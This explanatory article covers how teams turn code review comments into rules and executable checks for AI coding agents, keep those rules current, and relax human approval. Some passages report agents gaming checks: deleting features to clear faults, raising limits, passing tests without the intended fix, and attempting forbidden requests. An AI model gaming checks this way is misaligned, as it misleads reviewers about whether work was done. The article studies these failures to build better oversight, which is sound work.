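| BitsAI-CR | Developers often accept an existing automated rule, or human comments raise something those rules don't cover | Developers leave the flagged lines alone |

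Choosing rules by how often a comment recurs tends to favour common, minor complaints. Unexplained numbers in code made up 20.6% of BitsAI-CR's findings, while SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, made up 0.08%. A tool that relies on repetition would produce a rule about unexplained numbers long before one about SQL injection. Qodo partly avoids this by letting a single comment qualify if the reviewer has strong ownership of the code. One comment explaining the refund rule could be enough if it came from the engineer responsible for the shop's orders.

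A code change is better evidence that a review comment was useful than a thumbs-up is, because making a change takes some effort. But it is weak evidence when the author is an agent that acts on every comment, as on the Claude Code team. BitsAI-CR's measure is also imprecise, because it counts a comment as successful if any flagged line later changes, for whatever reason. By that measure, comments from ByteDance's human reviewers succeed only 35–46% of the time, so a comment that leads to no change isn't necessarily bad.

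Reactions are even scarcer, with developers giving explicit feedback on about 10% of AutoCommenter's comments in code review. Developers also reject correct comments, as they do with CodeRabbit. One developer at ByteDance disliked a warning about an unexplained "100" in the code. Dropping that rule would do little harm, but a rule that protects customers' addresses could be just as unpopular, and a tool that chooses rules by developers' reactions might drop it too.

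All of these tools keep few rules. Qodo generates at most ten per repository on its first run and five every two weeks after that. Zhao reports more than 44,000 learned rules across more than 110,000 repositories, or about two for every five repositories. Zhao also reports that authors resolved 78% of the problems Bugbot raised in a sample of public pull requests, up from 52% in July 2025. Cursor had made those improvements through offline experiments, so they aren't evidence for learned rules.

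### How Kleene turns a thread into a rule

A review agent can sometimes find a fault without a rule, even when reviewers have commented on that fault repeatedly and code authors have acted on the comment every time. GA technologies, a Japanese real-estate technology company, tests for this in its own review system, Kleene. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Kleene's developers, traces the system's rules from the original comments to their later use.

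Kleene starts with comment threads from merged pull requests, each consisting of a reviewer's comment on some lines of code and any replies. A language model carries out every step except the last:

1. **Filtering.** The model discards threads that don't generalise, have little value or repeat others. It does this in two rounds.
2. **Testing the model unaided.** Kleene restores the code to the version the reviewer saw, hides the comment and asks a model to review the change. The model gets up to three attempts. If any of them raises the same issue as the reviewer, Kleene discards the thread.
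3. **Drafting.** The model writes a candidate rule from each remaining thread.
4. **Merging duplicates.** It combines candidates that make the same point and drops any that an existing rule already covers.
5. **Two trial checks.** A review agent applies the draft to the original change, again without seeing the human comment. If it misses the fault, the model makes the rule more specific. The agent also tries the rule on an invented example, and if it misses that one, the model makes the rule more general. Kleene keeps the most general wording that passes both checks.
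6. **Deployment.** The rule goes into a folder in one repository, where Kleene's review agent can read it.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Threads collected | 3,579 |
| Threads that passed the first filter | 2,230 |
| Threads that passed the second filter | 961 |
| Threads with a recorded test of the unaided model | 974 |
| Threads whose issue the model never raised | 627 |
| Threads with a recorded draft | 567 |
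| Rules deployed | 544 |

The test has more threads than the filter before it because the early records are incomplete and the pipeline didn't always run the stages in order. The last row counts rules instead of threads. One thread can produce several rules, and several threads can produce the same rule.

The filters removed nearly three-quarters of the threads. In the test that followed, the model raised the reviewer's point unaided in 347 of 974 cases (36%). Those comments had passed the filters, and without the test they would have become probably unnecessary rules.

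The test is less informative about the other 627. A model can fail to raise a point because it lacks the team's knowledge or because the reviewer had a preference that no one else shares. Asada and colleagues didn't compare Kleene with a version that skips the test, so they can't say how much the test improves the rules.

A larger gap in the two trial checks is that both use only changes that contain the fault. A rule that is too narrow fails and gets rewritten, but one that is too broad can pass because it is never tested on a change the agent should not comment on.

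### From the length of a list to a loop

Asada and colleagues follow one comment through the whole process. The comment was on an interface definition, a file that describes which requests a service accepts. One kind of request contained a list of identifiers, and a reviewer suggested setting a minimum and maximum number of items, with a snippet showing the two settings.

Kleene's rule kept that instruction and added a reason: without an upper limit, queries, loops and calls to other services multiply with the number of items, which slows responses and could let an attacker overload the service.

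Two months later, a developer on another branch added an error notification inside a loop that handled records one at a time. Kleene objected that the notification was this kind of call, made once per item, and cited the rule. According to the records, the code then changed.

The later comment is reasonable, since a thousand failed records could produce a thousand notifications. But the reviewer had written about the length of a list in an interface definition, and the passage Kleene relied on has no basis in the thread. The reviewer may have been worried about the work needed to process each item, or may just have wanted the service to reject malformed requests. The model supplied its own reason, which led Kleene to flag a different kind of fault.

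### What 65 days of use showed

Developers ran Kleene 942 times between 7 July and 9 September 2026, usually before opening a pull request, so they could fix problems before a colleague saw them. In that period, 464 rules were in repositories where the agent that reads them ran at least once.

| What happened to the rule | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had at least one opportunity to use it | 464 | 100% |
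| A later comment named it | 259 | 55.8% |
| At least one of those comments was not withheld | 195 | 42.0% |
| A code change followed at least one of them | 94 | 20.3% |

The first drop is the largest, with 205 rules that no comment named. The agent first sees only a short description of when each rule applies, then opens the ones it considers relevant. Kleene doesn't log which rules the agent opens, so an unused rule may describe a situation that never came up again, or the agent may have overlooked it, or read it and correctly said nothing. Chance could also explain some of the 205. If the agent had spread its comments randomly over each repository's rules, about 130 would have gone unnamed. In practice, the 50 most often named rules accounted for 62.5% of the comments.

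The second drop comes from Kleene's own filter. The agent reports a problem only if it judges that the problem could cause a fault or future maintenance work, that it matters to others who write similar code, and that the argument would persuade the developer. The agent withheld about half of the 1,799 rule-based comments, and nobody assessed whether those decisions were right.

The 94 rules in the last row also include some from automatic mode, in which Kleene repairs the code itself, so a developer did not agree with every rule. Only 77 come from sessions in which developers made the decisions.

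The records show that rules reached people who had missed the original discussion. Asada and colleagues found 180 links from an old thread, through a rule, to a later comment that was followed by a code change. In 122 of them, the account that ran the later review belonged to someone who had neither written the original change nor commented in the thread. However, a link doesn't prove that the later developer received the original reviewer's point.

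Predicting which rules will be useful would let a team deploy only those. The researchers tried to do this using features such as a rule's length and whether it contains an example. Keeping the best-scoring half of the rules in each repository would have retained 53.8% of the rules that later produced a comment that wasn't withheld. Keeping a random half would have retained 49.2%, and the difference may be due to chance.

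They also found that comparing rules across a company can be misleading. Across repositories, the number of times Kleene had run in a repository seemed to predict which rules would lead to code changes, but within a single repository it predicted no better than chance. Rules in busy repositories had more opportunities to be used, so a rule may have many successes only because its repository is busy.

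### What the model added to the comments

The list limit example led Asada and colleagues to check how often rules went beyond the reviewer's words. They read all 103 comments that named any of 12 rules. Those comments relied on 56 clauses in the rules. Only 2 were explicit in the reviewer's thread. Another 38 matched part of what someone had written there but added conditions or steps, and the researchers could find no source for the remaining 16.

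These proportions may not hold for all of Kleene's rules. Ten of the 12 came from a group that had produced both withheld and other comments, and the researchers had already read the other two closely. A language model split the rules into clauses and classified them. One of the researchers then checked each rule as a whole and agreed with the model's classification for 11 of the 12. A clause with no source isn't necessarily one the reviewer would reject, because the reviewer may have believed it without writing it down.

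Turning a review comment into a rule requires some additions, since a comment about two settings in one file can't guide later reviews until someone explains when it applies. But colleagues may treat the whole rule as the reviewer's judgment when much of it came from a model. If the model guessed the reason for the comment wrongly, the agent will apply that guess to code the reviewer never considered.

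The comments also show why a team can't judge a rule by how often the agent names it. Excluding the 24 comments that the researchers had selected for closer reading, the agent asked for no change in 45 of the remaining 79. In 27 of those 45, it concluded that the rule applied but put off the change or decided that the code already met the rule's aim. In another case, a rule against repeated logic applied, but the agent asked for nothing because a note in the code and a linked issue already recorded the repetition, even though the rule contains no such exception.

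### Would the original comment have been enough?

If a model adds so much when it rewrites a thread as a rule, the rule should improve reviews. Asada and colleagues tested this with five rules that contain an exception. For each rule, they constructed four changes based on real files. Two contained a fault that the reviewer should report. The other two were nearly identical to these, but the rule didn't apply to one and its exception covered the other. Claude Opus 5 reviewed all 20 changes under three conditions: with no background knowledge, with the unedited thread, and with the extracted rule.

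| Knowledge supplied | Faults fully reported, of 10 | Unwanted requests where the rule didn't apply, of 5 | Unwanted requests where the exception held, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Original thread | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Extracted rule | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the original thread. In one thread, a reviewer asked a colleague in a single sentence to spell out "opportunity" instead of abbreviating it. Given only that sentence, the model flagged two other abbreviated names, "bk" and "phone_num", which it had not flagged without the thread.

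The model found two more faults with the rule than with the thread, but this may be luck. If the rule and the thread were equally good, there would be a one-in-four chance that both of the faults on which they differed favoured the rule. In those two cases, the model given the thread described the underlying problem but left out a detail that the scoring required. The rule might be more useful for preventing unwanted requests, because it states the exception, but five cases are too few to tell. The researchers could also see the rules when they built the cases. In two cases, they could confirm the correct answer only from the rule, so those cases test whether the model obeyed the rule, not whether the rule was right.

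Atlassian, the company behind the project-tracking tool Jira, gives its review agent past comments directly instead of rewriting them as rules. Atlassian's *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* describes how the agent looks for similar past work in the same repository and reads the old code changes and review comments. In a test on customers' pull requests in March 2026, authors acted on 41.9% of the agent's comments when it had both kinds of material, compared with 31.9% in the control group. The old code changes alone produced about half of the gain.

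That comparison may overstate the method's benefit. In an earlier trial inside the company, the agent found suitable past work for only 34 of the 120 reviews in the test group. If the 41.9% also covers only changes with a close precedent, those changes may have been easier to review. Atlassian also tried using history from other repositories but found no significant improvement, because the old comments referred to unfamiliar files and frameworks.

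An unedited thread preserves the reviewer's exact words. But the agent has to find the right thread each time, and the search may turn up advice that the team has since abandoned. A team can also read and correct 544 rules far more easily than 3,579 threads.

### Checking that the rule says what you meant

When a specialist's comment becomes a rule, she should compare the two before the rule takes effect. Asada and colleagues recommend comparing every extracted rule with its source threads, and the specialist is the best person to do this because she knows what she left out. She can mark each clause as something she meant, something she didn't say but agrees with, or something to delete.

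Suppose the shop's reviewer wrote only "use the shared time function here". A model might turn this into a rule that all code must convert times with the shared function, because separate conversions give inconsistent results. The reviewer knows that delivery estimates deliberately use the warehouse's time zone, which the shared function doesn't support. She didn't mention this because her comment was about the order filter. Without her correction, a review agent would keep flagging working delivery code, and a drafting agent might break it by switching it to the shared function.

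She should then test the rule by giving the review agent two changes, one that duplicates the function and one that calculates a delivery estimate. The agent should comment only on the first. Kleene's trial checks lack cases like the second, where the agent should not comment.

Some current tools can activate mined rules before anyone has approved them. Qodo links each rule to its source pull requests, so a specialist can find what she wrote. For customers who joined since 1 September 2026, it activates new rules automatically unless they change the setting. Earlier customers approve each rule first by default. Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* announces that Bugbot also promotes rules automatically once it has enough evidence. A user's post on Cursor's forum, *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, asks for a way to hold each rule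 until a person has approved it, and for a record of the comments behind it.

A team with hundreds of unchecked rules could start with the ones its agent cites most often, since those already affect reviews. If the original reviewer has left, whoever now owns the code has to decide whether to keep a rule, and the team should delete any rule that nobody will defend.

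## Turning recurring review comments into executable checks

A written rule, even one that a specialist has corrected and kept, works only if a model reads it, recognises when it applies and follows it. An executable check in the online shop's merge gate stops an agent from merging a duplicate of the shared time function, even if the agent has never seen the rule about it. In the experiment reported in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, one agent attempted forbidden requests in five of 90 steps, including two with a rules file in place. A filter in front of the service blocked all of those requests.

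In *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), Birgitta Böckeler, a software engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, calls these two kinds of control guides and sensors. She writes that a guide, such as an instruction file, steers the agent before it acts and makes a good first attempt more likely, but a team with only guides never finds out whether they worked. A sensor examines the result and gives the agent feedback so that it can correct itself. Without guides, though, the agent keeps making the same mistake and then fixing it.

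Some sensors, such as review agents, rely on a model's judgment. They are slow and expensive, and their answers vary. Linters and tests take milliseconds or seconds and give reliable answers, so an agent can run them after every edit. Böckeler advises teams to improve their guides or sensors whenever the same problem occurs several times.

### Which comments can become programs

A comment can become a check if someone can state a condition that a program can observe in the change. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, sorts the rules in instruction files by where a violation would be visible. These examples come from the file for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor:

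| What the rule governs | Rule | Where a violation is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Never compile with `npm run compile` | In the command, before it runs |
| Source code | Put brackets around a function's parameters only when necessary | In the text of the file |
| Structure | Layers run from the base code up to the main application | In the files that each file imports |
| Design | Don't use another component's stored settings to change that component | Nowhere that a program can reliably detect |

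For the last kind, Sharma has a model judge the change and issue a warning, which doesn't block the agent.

Some rules, such as the shop's rule about cancelled orders, can be checked only by running the program. A test could create a cancelled order with an unpaid refund, open the customer's order list and fail if the order is missing.

A rule that is clear in prose can still take several steps to check automatically. Android's standard linter warns developers not to give Android's secure random number generator a fixed starting value, or seed, because anyone who knew the seed could predict the numbers. The linter has to find every call that sets a seed, confirm that the call belongs to the secure generator (other classes may have a method of the same name), and determine whether the seed is constant.

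### From one comment to a linter rule

The shop's reviewer wrote "use the shared time function here" on the order filter, but her rule has to exempt delivery estimates, which use the warehouse's time zone. Suppose all the shop's code for converting times relies on one time-zone library. She can then restate her comment as a condition on imports:

| Part of the check | Content |
|---|---|
| Condition | A file outside the `shared/time` and `delivery` folders imports the time-zone library |
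| Case that must fail | The order filter as the agent first wrote it, with its own conversion function |
| Cases that must pass | The order filter using the shared function; the delivery estimate |
| Error message | "Don't import the time-zone library here. Call `toCustomerTime` from `shared/time`, so that every page shows the customer the same time. If that function can't handle your case, leave this check failing and explain why in the pull request." |

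Böckeler's *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) describes a real rule of this form, used in a dashboard that she had agents rebuild with almost no written guides. The check fails if code that fetches data from other services imports anything from the layer above it. Test files are exempt, and the error message explains the layers. Agents broke her layer rules a handful of times, then corrected themselves after reading the message. She also had to require every new file to be in a known folder, because agents created new folders that her rules didn't cover. The shop's rule avoids this gap by applying everywhere except in two named folders.

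The wording of the error message seems to matter. Böckeler let agents slightly raise limits, such as the maximum length of a file, when they thought restructuring the code was unnecessary or impossible. The only limit they often raised was the one on how many branches a function may have, and she later discovered that this was the one whose error message lacked repair instructions. When she pushed them, they suggested good ways to simplify the code.

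An experiment in *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) also suggests that precise feedback helps. Wynter planted 31 faults, mostly violations of project rules, in 25 pull requests and asked three Claude models to repair them. The models worked either alone or with findings from a commercial checker that gave each fault's location and the goal of the repair. With the findings, the success rate rose from 26% to 69% for the smallest model, from 46% to 90% for the middle one and from 45% to 93% for the largest, counting only repairs that compiled and kept the feature.

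Wynter's company sells the checker. The models working alone also had to infer most of the rules from the code, so the experiment doesn't compare a check with the same rule in an instruction file. It does show that agents can usually repair a violation when given an exact description of it. Nine free analysis tools on their standard settings found only eight of the 31 faults, which is a reason for teams to write checks for their own rules.

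A model can write most of the checking program. Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, gave four models plain-language descriptions of 113 real checks. Each model had five attempts per check, with error messages from the compiler and from tests whose code it couldn't see. When the models could also consult the linter's documentation, they produced working checks for 57–85% of the descriptions. Model fees were 12 to 26 cents per working check, so most of the cost of a new check is probably the time a person spends choosing the condition and the cases.

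Each generated check needs a test case that it must flag, because a check that never reports anything passes every case in which it should stay silent. Among generated checks that compiled but never passed their tests, 87% missed faults they should have reported, and nearly half reported nothing at all. False alarms may be more common than these figures suggest, because the tests didn't always penalise extra warnings.

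The models also worked from better descriptions than most reviewers provide. Fakorede and colleagues rejected 22 of 152 candidate checks because the official description omitted something the tests required. A short review comment usually omits more, so the person who wrote it should choose the test cases.

### Checks on code and documentation at OpenAI

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI relied on checks to keep a codebase consistent while people reviewed very little of it. The code in each business area has six layers, from data types to the user interface. Custom linters and structural tests, which examine how code is organised, reject any dependency that runs in the wrong direction. Other linters enforce naming conventions, the format of log entries, limits on file size and some reliability requirements. The team writes the linters' error messages so that they put repair instructions into the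 agent's context.

The team tries to enforce the result it needs and let Codex choose the method. For example, Codex must validate data where it enters the system but may use any library to do so. A check that required a particular library would be easier to write, but it would reject code that validated the data properly in another way.

The documentation has its own checks. At first the team put everything into one large AGENTS.md file, which left the agent less room for the task and the code, quickly went out of date and was hard to check automatically. The engineers replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of more detailed documents. Linters and CI jobs now check that these documents are current, correctly structured and linked to one another. A "doc-gardening" agent also looks for passages that no longer match the code's behaviour and opens pull requests to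 correct them. This division of work is sensible because a linter can find a broken link but often can't tell whether a paragraph is still true.

Lopopolo's team turns review comments, refactors and users' bug reports into documentation updates or builds them directly into its tools. When documentation isn't enough, he writes, "we promote the rule into code". One of the team's principles, which tells agents to prefer shared packages to helper functions they write themselves, is nearly the same as the shop's rule. He doesn't report how many comments became checks or how often the checks found violations, so we can't tell from his account how much review time they saved.

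### What engineers say about promoting comments

Some engineers outside the AI companies describe the same practice. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners: a software architect who is also a chief technology officer, two team leaders and two front-end engineers. They chose the five from 50 people who had completed a survey of a Swiss university's computer science alumni. Stolze sorted the interviews by theme and discussed the preliminary findings with four of the five, who confirmed, qualified or contradicted them.

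The interviewees' teams divided the work among written guidance, executable checks and human judgment, which the paper calls layered supervision. One interviewee estimated that reviewing a generated implementation takes three to four times as long as generating it. Two interviewees had added automated checks for duplicated code, misused dependencies and architecture violations. From these accounts, Stolze and Strässle describe a pattern in which a team treats every recurring review comment as a candidate for a linter rule, leaving reviewers more time for questions that depend on context. They do not recommend the pattern, because other teams would have to adapt it to their own circumstances.

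An engineer at a digital agency, who is also the paper's second author, gave the firmest statement of this practice: "If a rule is relevant, it must be enforced through linting". Stolze selected and verified the engineer's quotations, and had settled the themes before the engineer became a co-author. But the study is weak evidence that the practice is common, and it didn't measure whether the practice saves time. The engineer also warned that his team's methods suit a modern, consistent codebase and would probably not work in an old one.

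A team that adds a check must also decide whether to keep the written rule. Stolze and Strässle find that the two usually coexist, with the check catching violations when an agent ignores the text. But dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, count this repetition as a fault because it takes up space in the agent's context. They flagged it in 62 of 100 instruction files from popular open-source projects. They are clearly right about indentation, which a formatter corrects instantly. But the shop might keep its sentence about the shared function, since it could save an agent from writing a whole function and then deleting it.

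IT Brew's *How Docusign is leaning in on AI (and code review and champions)* reports that Docusign, which makes software for signing and managing agreements, has put some of its rules into a review agent, including rules on how code may access databases. About five senior engineers developed the company's safeguards with feedback from roughly 75 colleagues, about one per team. Human reviewers remain accountable for code that reaches production. A review agent can consider the context of a database query, but it may miss a violation it caught the day before. If the rule is that only certain folders may import the database library, a linter would enforce it more dependably.

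### Converting a whole instruction file

Sharma's system, ContextCov, converts every rule in an instruction file instead of waiting for a reviewer to repeat a comment. It works in four steps:

1. It splits the file into separate instructions and keeps the headings above each one, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't apply to the whole project.
2. A model rewrites each instruction as a complete rule and decides whether it governs commands, source code, structure or design.
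3. Claude Code writes a checking program for each rule, tries it on the repository and revises it if it seems to raise false alarms. For rules about design, it writes instructions for a judging model instead. Developers can edit the checks before using them.
4. While an agent works, the system blocks forbidden commands and reports violations in the code so that the agent can correct them.

Sharma tested this on 300 tasks from 12 Python projects. When the agent only had the rules in its instructions, 67.0% of its final changes had no violations. When it also received up to five rounds of feedback from ContextCov, the figure was 88.3%. The feedback didn't reduce the share of tasks the agent solved, which was 57.3% with ContextCov and 53.0% without it. The average task took 422 seconds with ContextCov, compared with 328 without it.

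The compliance figures overstate the advantage because only one agent could correct its work using the checks that later scored both. The experiment shows that agents can fix most of what a check reports, but the share of changes that followed the rules as intended may be below 88.3%, because violations that the checks missed didn't count.

The checks also raised false alarms. People examined a sample of 384 violations that ContextCov had reported in the projects' existing code and agreed with 82.81% of them, so about one in six was wrong. A model had written the instruction files from the projects' documentation and settings, and real files may contain vaguer rules that are harder to convert into checks.

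In a third version of the experiment, a critic model reviewed the agent's work against the written rules, and only 50.3% of the changes (151 of 300) were free of violations. That figure is doubtful because the paper reports the same result, and the same average of 1.01 violations per change, under both the executable checks and the critic's own judgment. Two different measures would be unlikely to agree so exactly.

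Sharma interprets ambiguous rules strictly because, he argues, a developer can correct a false alarm, while a missed violation stays in the code. "Use pnpm", for instance, blocks three other package managers throughout the project. But strict interpretation can turn a description into a ban. VS Code's file lists four subfolders of the main application and says what each contains. ContextCov's check rejects files in any other subfolder, although one of Sharma's examples mentions existing code in a fifth. A specialist who reviewed the check would probably notice this before it blocked anyone's work.

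### When a check pays for itself

Someone has to build each automated check, investigate its false alarms and update it, although one of the Swiss interviewees said that automatic enforcement "costs me nothing". In an invented example, reviewers make the same comment 12 times a month and each instance takes 10 minutes, or 120 minutes in total. A check that catches 90% of the cases saves 108 of those minutes. If false alarms take 18 minutes a month and upkeep takes 15, the net saving is 75 minutes a month. If the check took 150 minutes to build, it would save that much time in two months.

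The result depends heavily on how often the comment recurs:

| Scenario | Minutes saved on comments | False alarms and upkeep | Net saving per month | Time to repay 150 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 comments a month | 108 | 33 | 75 | 2 months |
| 12 comments, twice the time on false alarms | 108 | 51 | 57 | 2.6 months |
| 6 comments | 54 | 33 | 21 | 7.1 months |
| 3 comments | 27 | 33 | −6 | Never |

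With these figures, a check never saves as much time as it takes if the comment comes up fewer than four times a month. Eighteen minutes would be enough to handle two false alarms at nine minutes each. The shop could expect about that many if its check were as accurate as ContextCov's, which would raise roughly two false alarms for every 11 correct ones.

The calculation leaves out the time reviewers spend looking for the fault. At 90%, about one case a month still gets past the check. The shop's reviewer could stop looking for duplicate time functions and accept an occasional one, which would save more time than the table shows. She couldn't do that with a fault that exposed customers' addresses. A check for such a fault might find a violation only once every few years and never save time, but preventing a single leak could justify building it.

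### What a check can't decide

No program can determine whether customers want the date filter, because the answer isn't in the code. Böckeler also thinks neither programs nor models reliably detect when an agent has misdiagnosed a problem, misunderstood its instructions or added something unnecessary.

It's also hard to write a check for whether a design will stay easy to change. In Böckeler's dashboard, a small change to how users chose a date range required edits to more than 40 files. The layer rules couldn't prevent this, because the same values could pass through dozens of files without any import running in a forbidden direction. When she had a model look for design problems using only counts of the connections between files, it criticised two parts she had deliberately connected to many others. A model that read the code itself gave much better advice and found the date-range problem.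 But a second run found an issue the first had missed, and she suggests running such an analysis several times when the result matters.

### Passing a check while missing its purpose

An agent can also make a check pass without doing what the reviewer wanted. In Wynter's experiment, the simplest way to clear a fault was often to delete the new file that contained it, which also removed the feature. The largest model did this in 44 of 125 runs when it worked alone. The commercial checker includes a second check for deleted files. With that check off, the three models removed features in 19, 29 and 17 of 125 runs, compared with 7, 2 and 0 with it on.

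Agents can also evade a check in less obvious ways. When Böckeler limited the length of files and functions, agents broke up long pieces of code, which often improved it. In the user interface, however, they produced a growing chain of small components that passed more and more values to one another. Each component met the limit, but the complexity had moved into the connections between them.

Tests have the same weakness. In one of Böckeler's files, the tests ran every statement but didn't check the results, so they still passed after a tool deliberately altered the code in 13 different ways. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) found generated changes that passed every test without making the intended fix, particularly where nobody had added a test for it. METR's maintainers rejected many changes that had passed the tests, partly for the same reason.

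The shop's linter rule would be easy to get around. An agent could calculate the time difference without importing the library, or put its conversion function in the exempt `delivery` folder. It could also add a comment that makes the linter skip the line. The shop can prevent some of this by requiring a person's approval for any edit to the linter's settings and by testing that the order filter shows the right dates.

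It could also list every new exemption at the top of the pull request. Böckeler allowed agents to suppress some warnings if they gave a reason, and she found those exceptions a good place to start her reviews. The shop's list should also include any new time conversion in the `delivery` folder, because only someone who knows how the warehouse works can tell whether the conversion belongs in that folder.

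## Keeping rules current and deciding when a person need no longer approve

The shop's linter rule exempts delivery estimates because the shared time function doesn't support the warehouse's time zone. If someone later adds that support, the exemption will no longer be needed, but the check will keep passing, so nobody will have a reason to look at it. Written rules also go out of date without anyone noticing, and agents keep following them.

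### Who reviews a change to the rules

Instruction files usually change without much scrutiny. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files in 2,246 popular GitHub projects. Reviewers raised a real concern about the instructions in only 792 of them (27.6%). One reason is that 69% also changed other files. In 949 cases, reviewers commented but said nothing relevant about the instructions.

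Human and AI reviewers looked for different things. The table shows some of their concerns as a share of each group's comments.

| Concern | Human comments | AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something the agent needs is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The text is too obvious or empty to be useful | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| The rule shouldn't exist, even if accurate | 3.9% | 0.2% |
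| The text is out of date | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| The text refers to something that never existed | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| The text conflicts with another rule or source | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

A PrivateBin reviewer, for example, noticed that the instructions mentioned a `public` directory that the repository doesn't have. A LangChain reviewer objected to a written instruction that duplicated a linter's work.

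Yang and colleagues then ran three agents on 446 of the pull requests, with access to the whole repository. Codex raised 1.3% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together they raised 6.9%. The pull requests' authors had acted on 71% of the missed concerns with a known outcome.

These figures probably understate what the agents can do. Each agent ran its ordinary review once, and nearly a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters. An agent asked whether each rule was true, necessary and current might find more. Also, no one measured how many of one person's concerns a second person would have raised. Still, a team that relies on ordinary AI review for its instruction file is likely to miss most of what a knowledgeable colleague would question.

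A review agent may also load the edited file as its own instructions. Yang and colleagues report several cases in which agents followed the rules they were supposed to assess. A team could avoid this by having the agent read its instructions from the main branch, as Claude Approvals does with its policy file.

### Rules that were never true

Some rules are wrong from the start. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compared instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects with the code. Only about 2.2% of the paths named in the files were wrong, a rate similar to that in READMEs. When a code change made a path out of date, developers corrected or removed 61% of the affected statements, usually in the same commit. The rest tended to stay wrong, although the study followed most statements for less than two months.

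Rules about which parts of a system may import other parts were much less accurate. Of the 184 that a program could check, at least 33 (18%) were already broken when someone added them. The true number is probably higher, because the checker had missed a violation in 5 of 40 rules it had passed. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file.

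One file prohibited a standard JSON library in business code that already imported it in 107 places. Another prohibited a user-interface library and explained that the project was "actively removing" it. Existing code violates the second rule too, but an agent can tell from the explanation that the rule describes a goal and that it shouldn't copy the old code. Ghimire and Damian recommend marking such goals and checking rules when they are written. The shop could run its linter rule on all its existing code on the first day, list the violations it finds as temporary exceptions, and reject any new violations.

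Projects with several instruction files can also give different agents conflicting instructions. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, describe a location-tracking project whose AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md specify different formatting tools. In 62 of the 386 pairs of matching sections they examined (16.1%), an agent would behave differently depending on which file it read, though some of these pairs applied to different parts of a project. The simplest remedy is to keep the rules in one file and have the other point to it. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found that 1,722 of the 2,388 popular projects with both files do this.

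### Why old rules stay

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions through the history of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39. People seldom removed instructions one at a time. About two-thirds of the deleted instructions disappeared in rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file, and afterwards the files grew again.

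Chakrabarti's explanation is that anyone can add a rule, but deleting one safely requires knowing why it is there. Only 0.9% of the instructions included the original reason. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it, and authors deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. Both findings are consistent with maintainers forgetting the reasons. This fitted the data better than another possible explanation, that old rules survive because the bad ones are deleted early.

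Removing one rule at a time only partly tests whether the rules are still needed. If two rules prevent the same mistake, an engineer can remove either one without any effect, but the mistake returns when both are gone. A complete test of 39 rules would have to cover every combination of kept and removed rules, about 550 billion in all.

Pruning rules is much easier when the reason for each one is recorded. In a small experiment on 11 repositories, Chakrabarti had a model prune real instruction files. Without recorded reasons, it deleted 6.0% of a file, and agents then met 37.6% of the requirements tested. With reasons reconstructed from the project's history, it deleted 17.1%, and agents met 44.2%. Other models judged the results, so the gain needs confirmation. Chakrabarti still recommends that a person take part in deletions and that automated pruning leave safety rules alone.

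### Who owns a rule and when to delete it

Shanto and colleagues report that the median instruction file has one recorded author and that, averaged across formats, only 18.8% of files identify who is responsible for anything. If a file's only recorded author leaves, its rules may have no owner.

Whoever is responsible for the code a rule governs should own the rule. At the shop, the engineer responsible for orders would own the refund rule even if a colleague's comment had prompted it, because she deals with the consequences of keeping or dropping it. Anyone, including an agent, could propose an edit, but the merge gate should require the owner's approval. Agents should not approve changes to their own rules. Putting rule edits in a separate pull request would also make them harder to overlook.

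Shanto and colleagues suggest reviewing a rule after an agent makes an error, after a related change to the repository, and periodically. They have not tested this schedule. They also warn against adding a rule after every error, since the existing instructions may be unrelated to the error.

The owner should delete a rule when the code or decision behind it no longer exists. She can also delete it if an executable check does the same job, or if agents do equally well without it in repeated trials. Many Kleene rules were never named in a comment, but lack of use is a weaker reason to delete a rule, since the rule may guard against a rare but serious fault.

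Aggarwal and Ghalaty's rule format already includes a reason and a source. It would need only two more fields, an owner and a condition for deletion. For the shop's time rule, that condition could be "when the linter covers this and agents no longer write their own function first".

### From approving every change to approving a sample

Good rules leave a reviewer with less to correct, but she still has to approve each change until someone with authority decides she no longer needs to. The person who answers for the code should also make that decision. Many teams may be relaxing their reviews without anyone making it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' code, while only 20% reported logging or auditing what agents do.

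A more deliberate procedure would cover one class of change at a time. Suppose the shop chooses changes to how its order pages display existing data, excluding permissions and payments. It first defines a serious fault, such as hiding a customer's orders or showing the wrong ones. It then proceeds as follows:

1. A person reviews every change after the automated checks and review agents have passed it, and records any serious fault that remains.
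2. After an agreed number of changes without such a fault, a program selects a random sample, perhaps one change in five, for human review. It does so only once the agent has finished, so the agent can't treat those changes differently. The others merge without human approval.
3. The shop returns to full approval after a serious fault in any change, sampled or not. It does the same when it adopts a new model or gives the agents a new kind of task.

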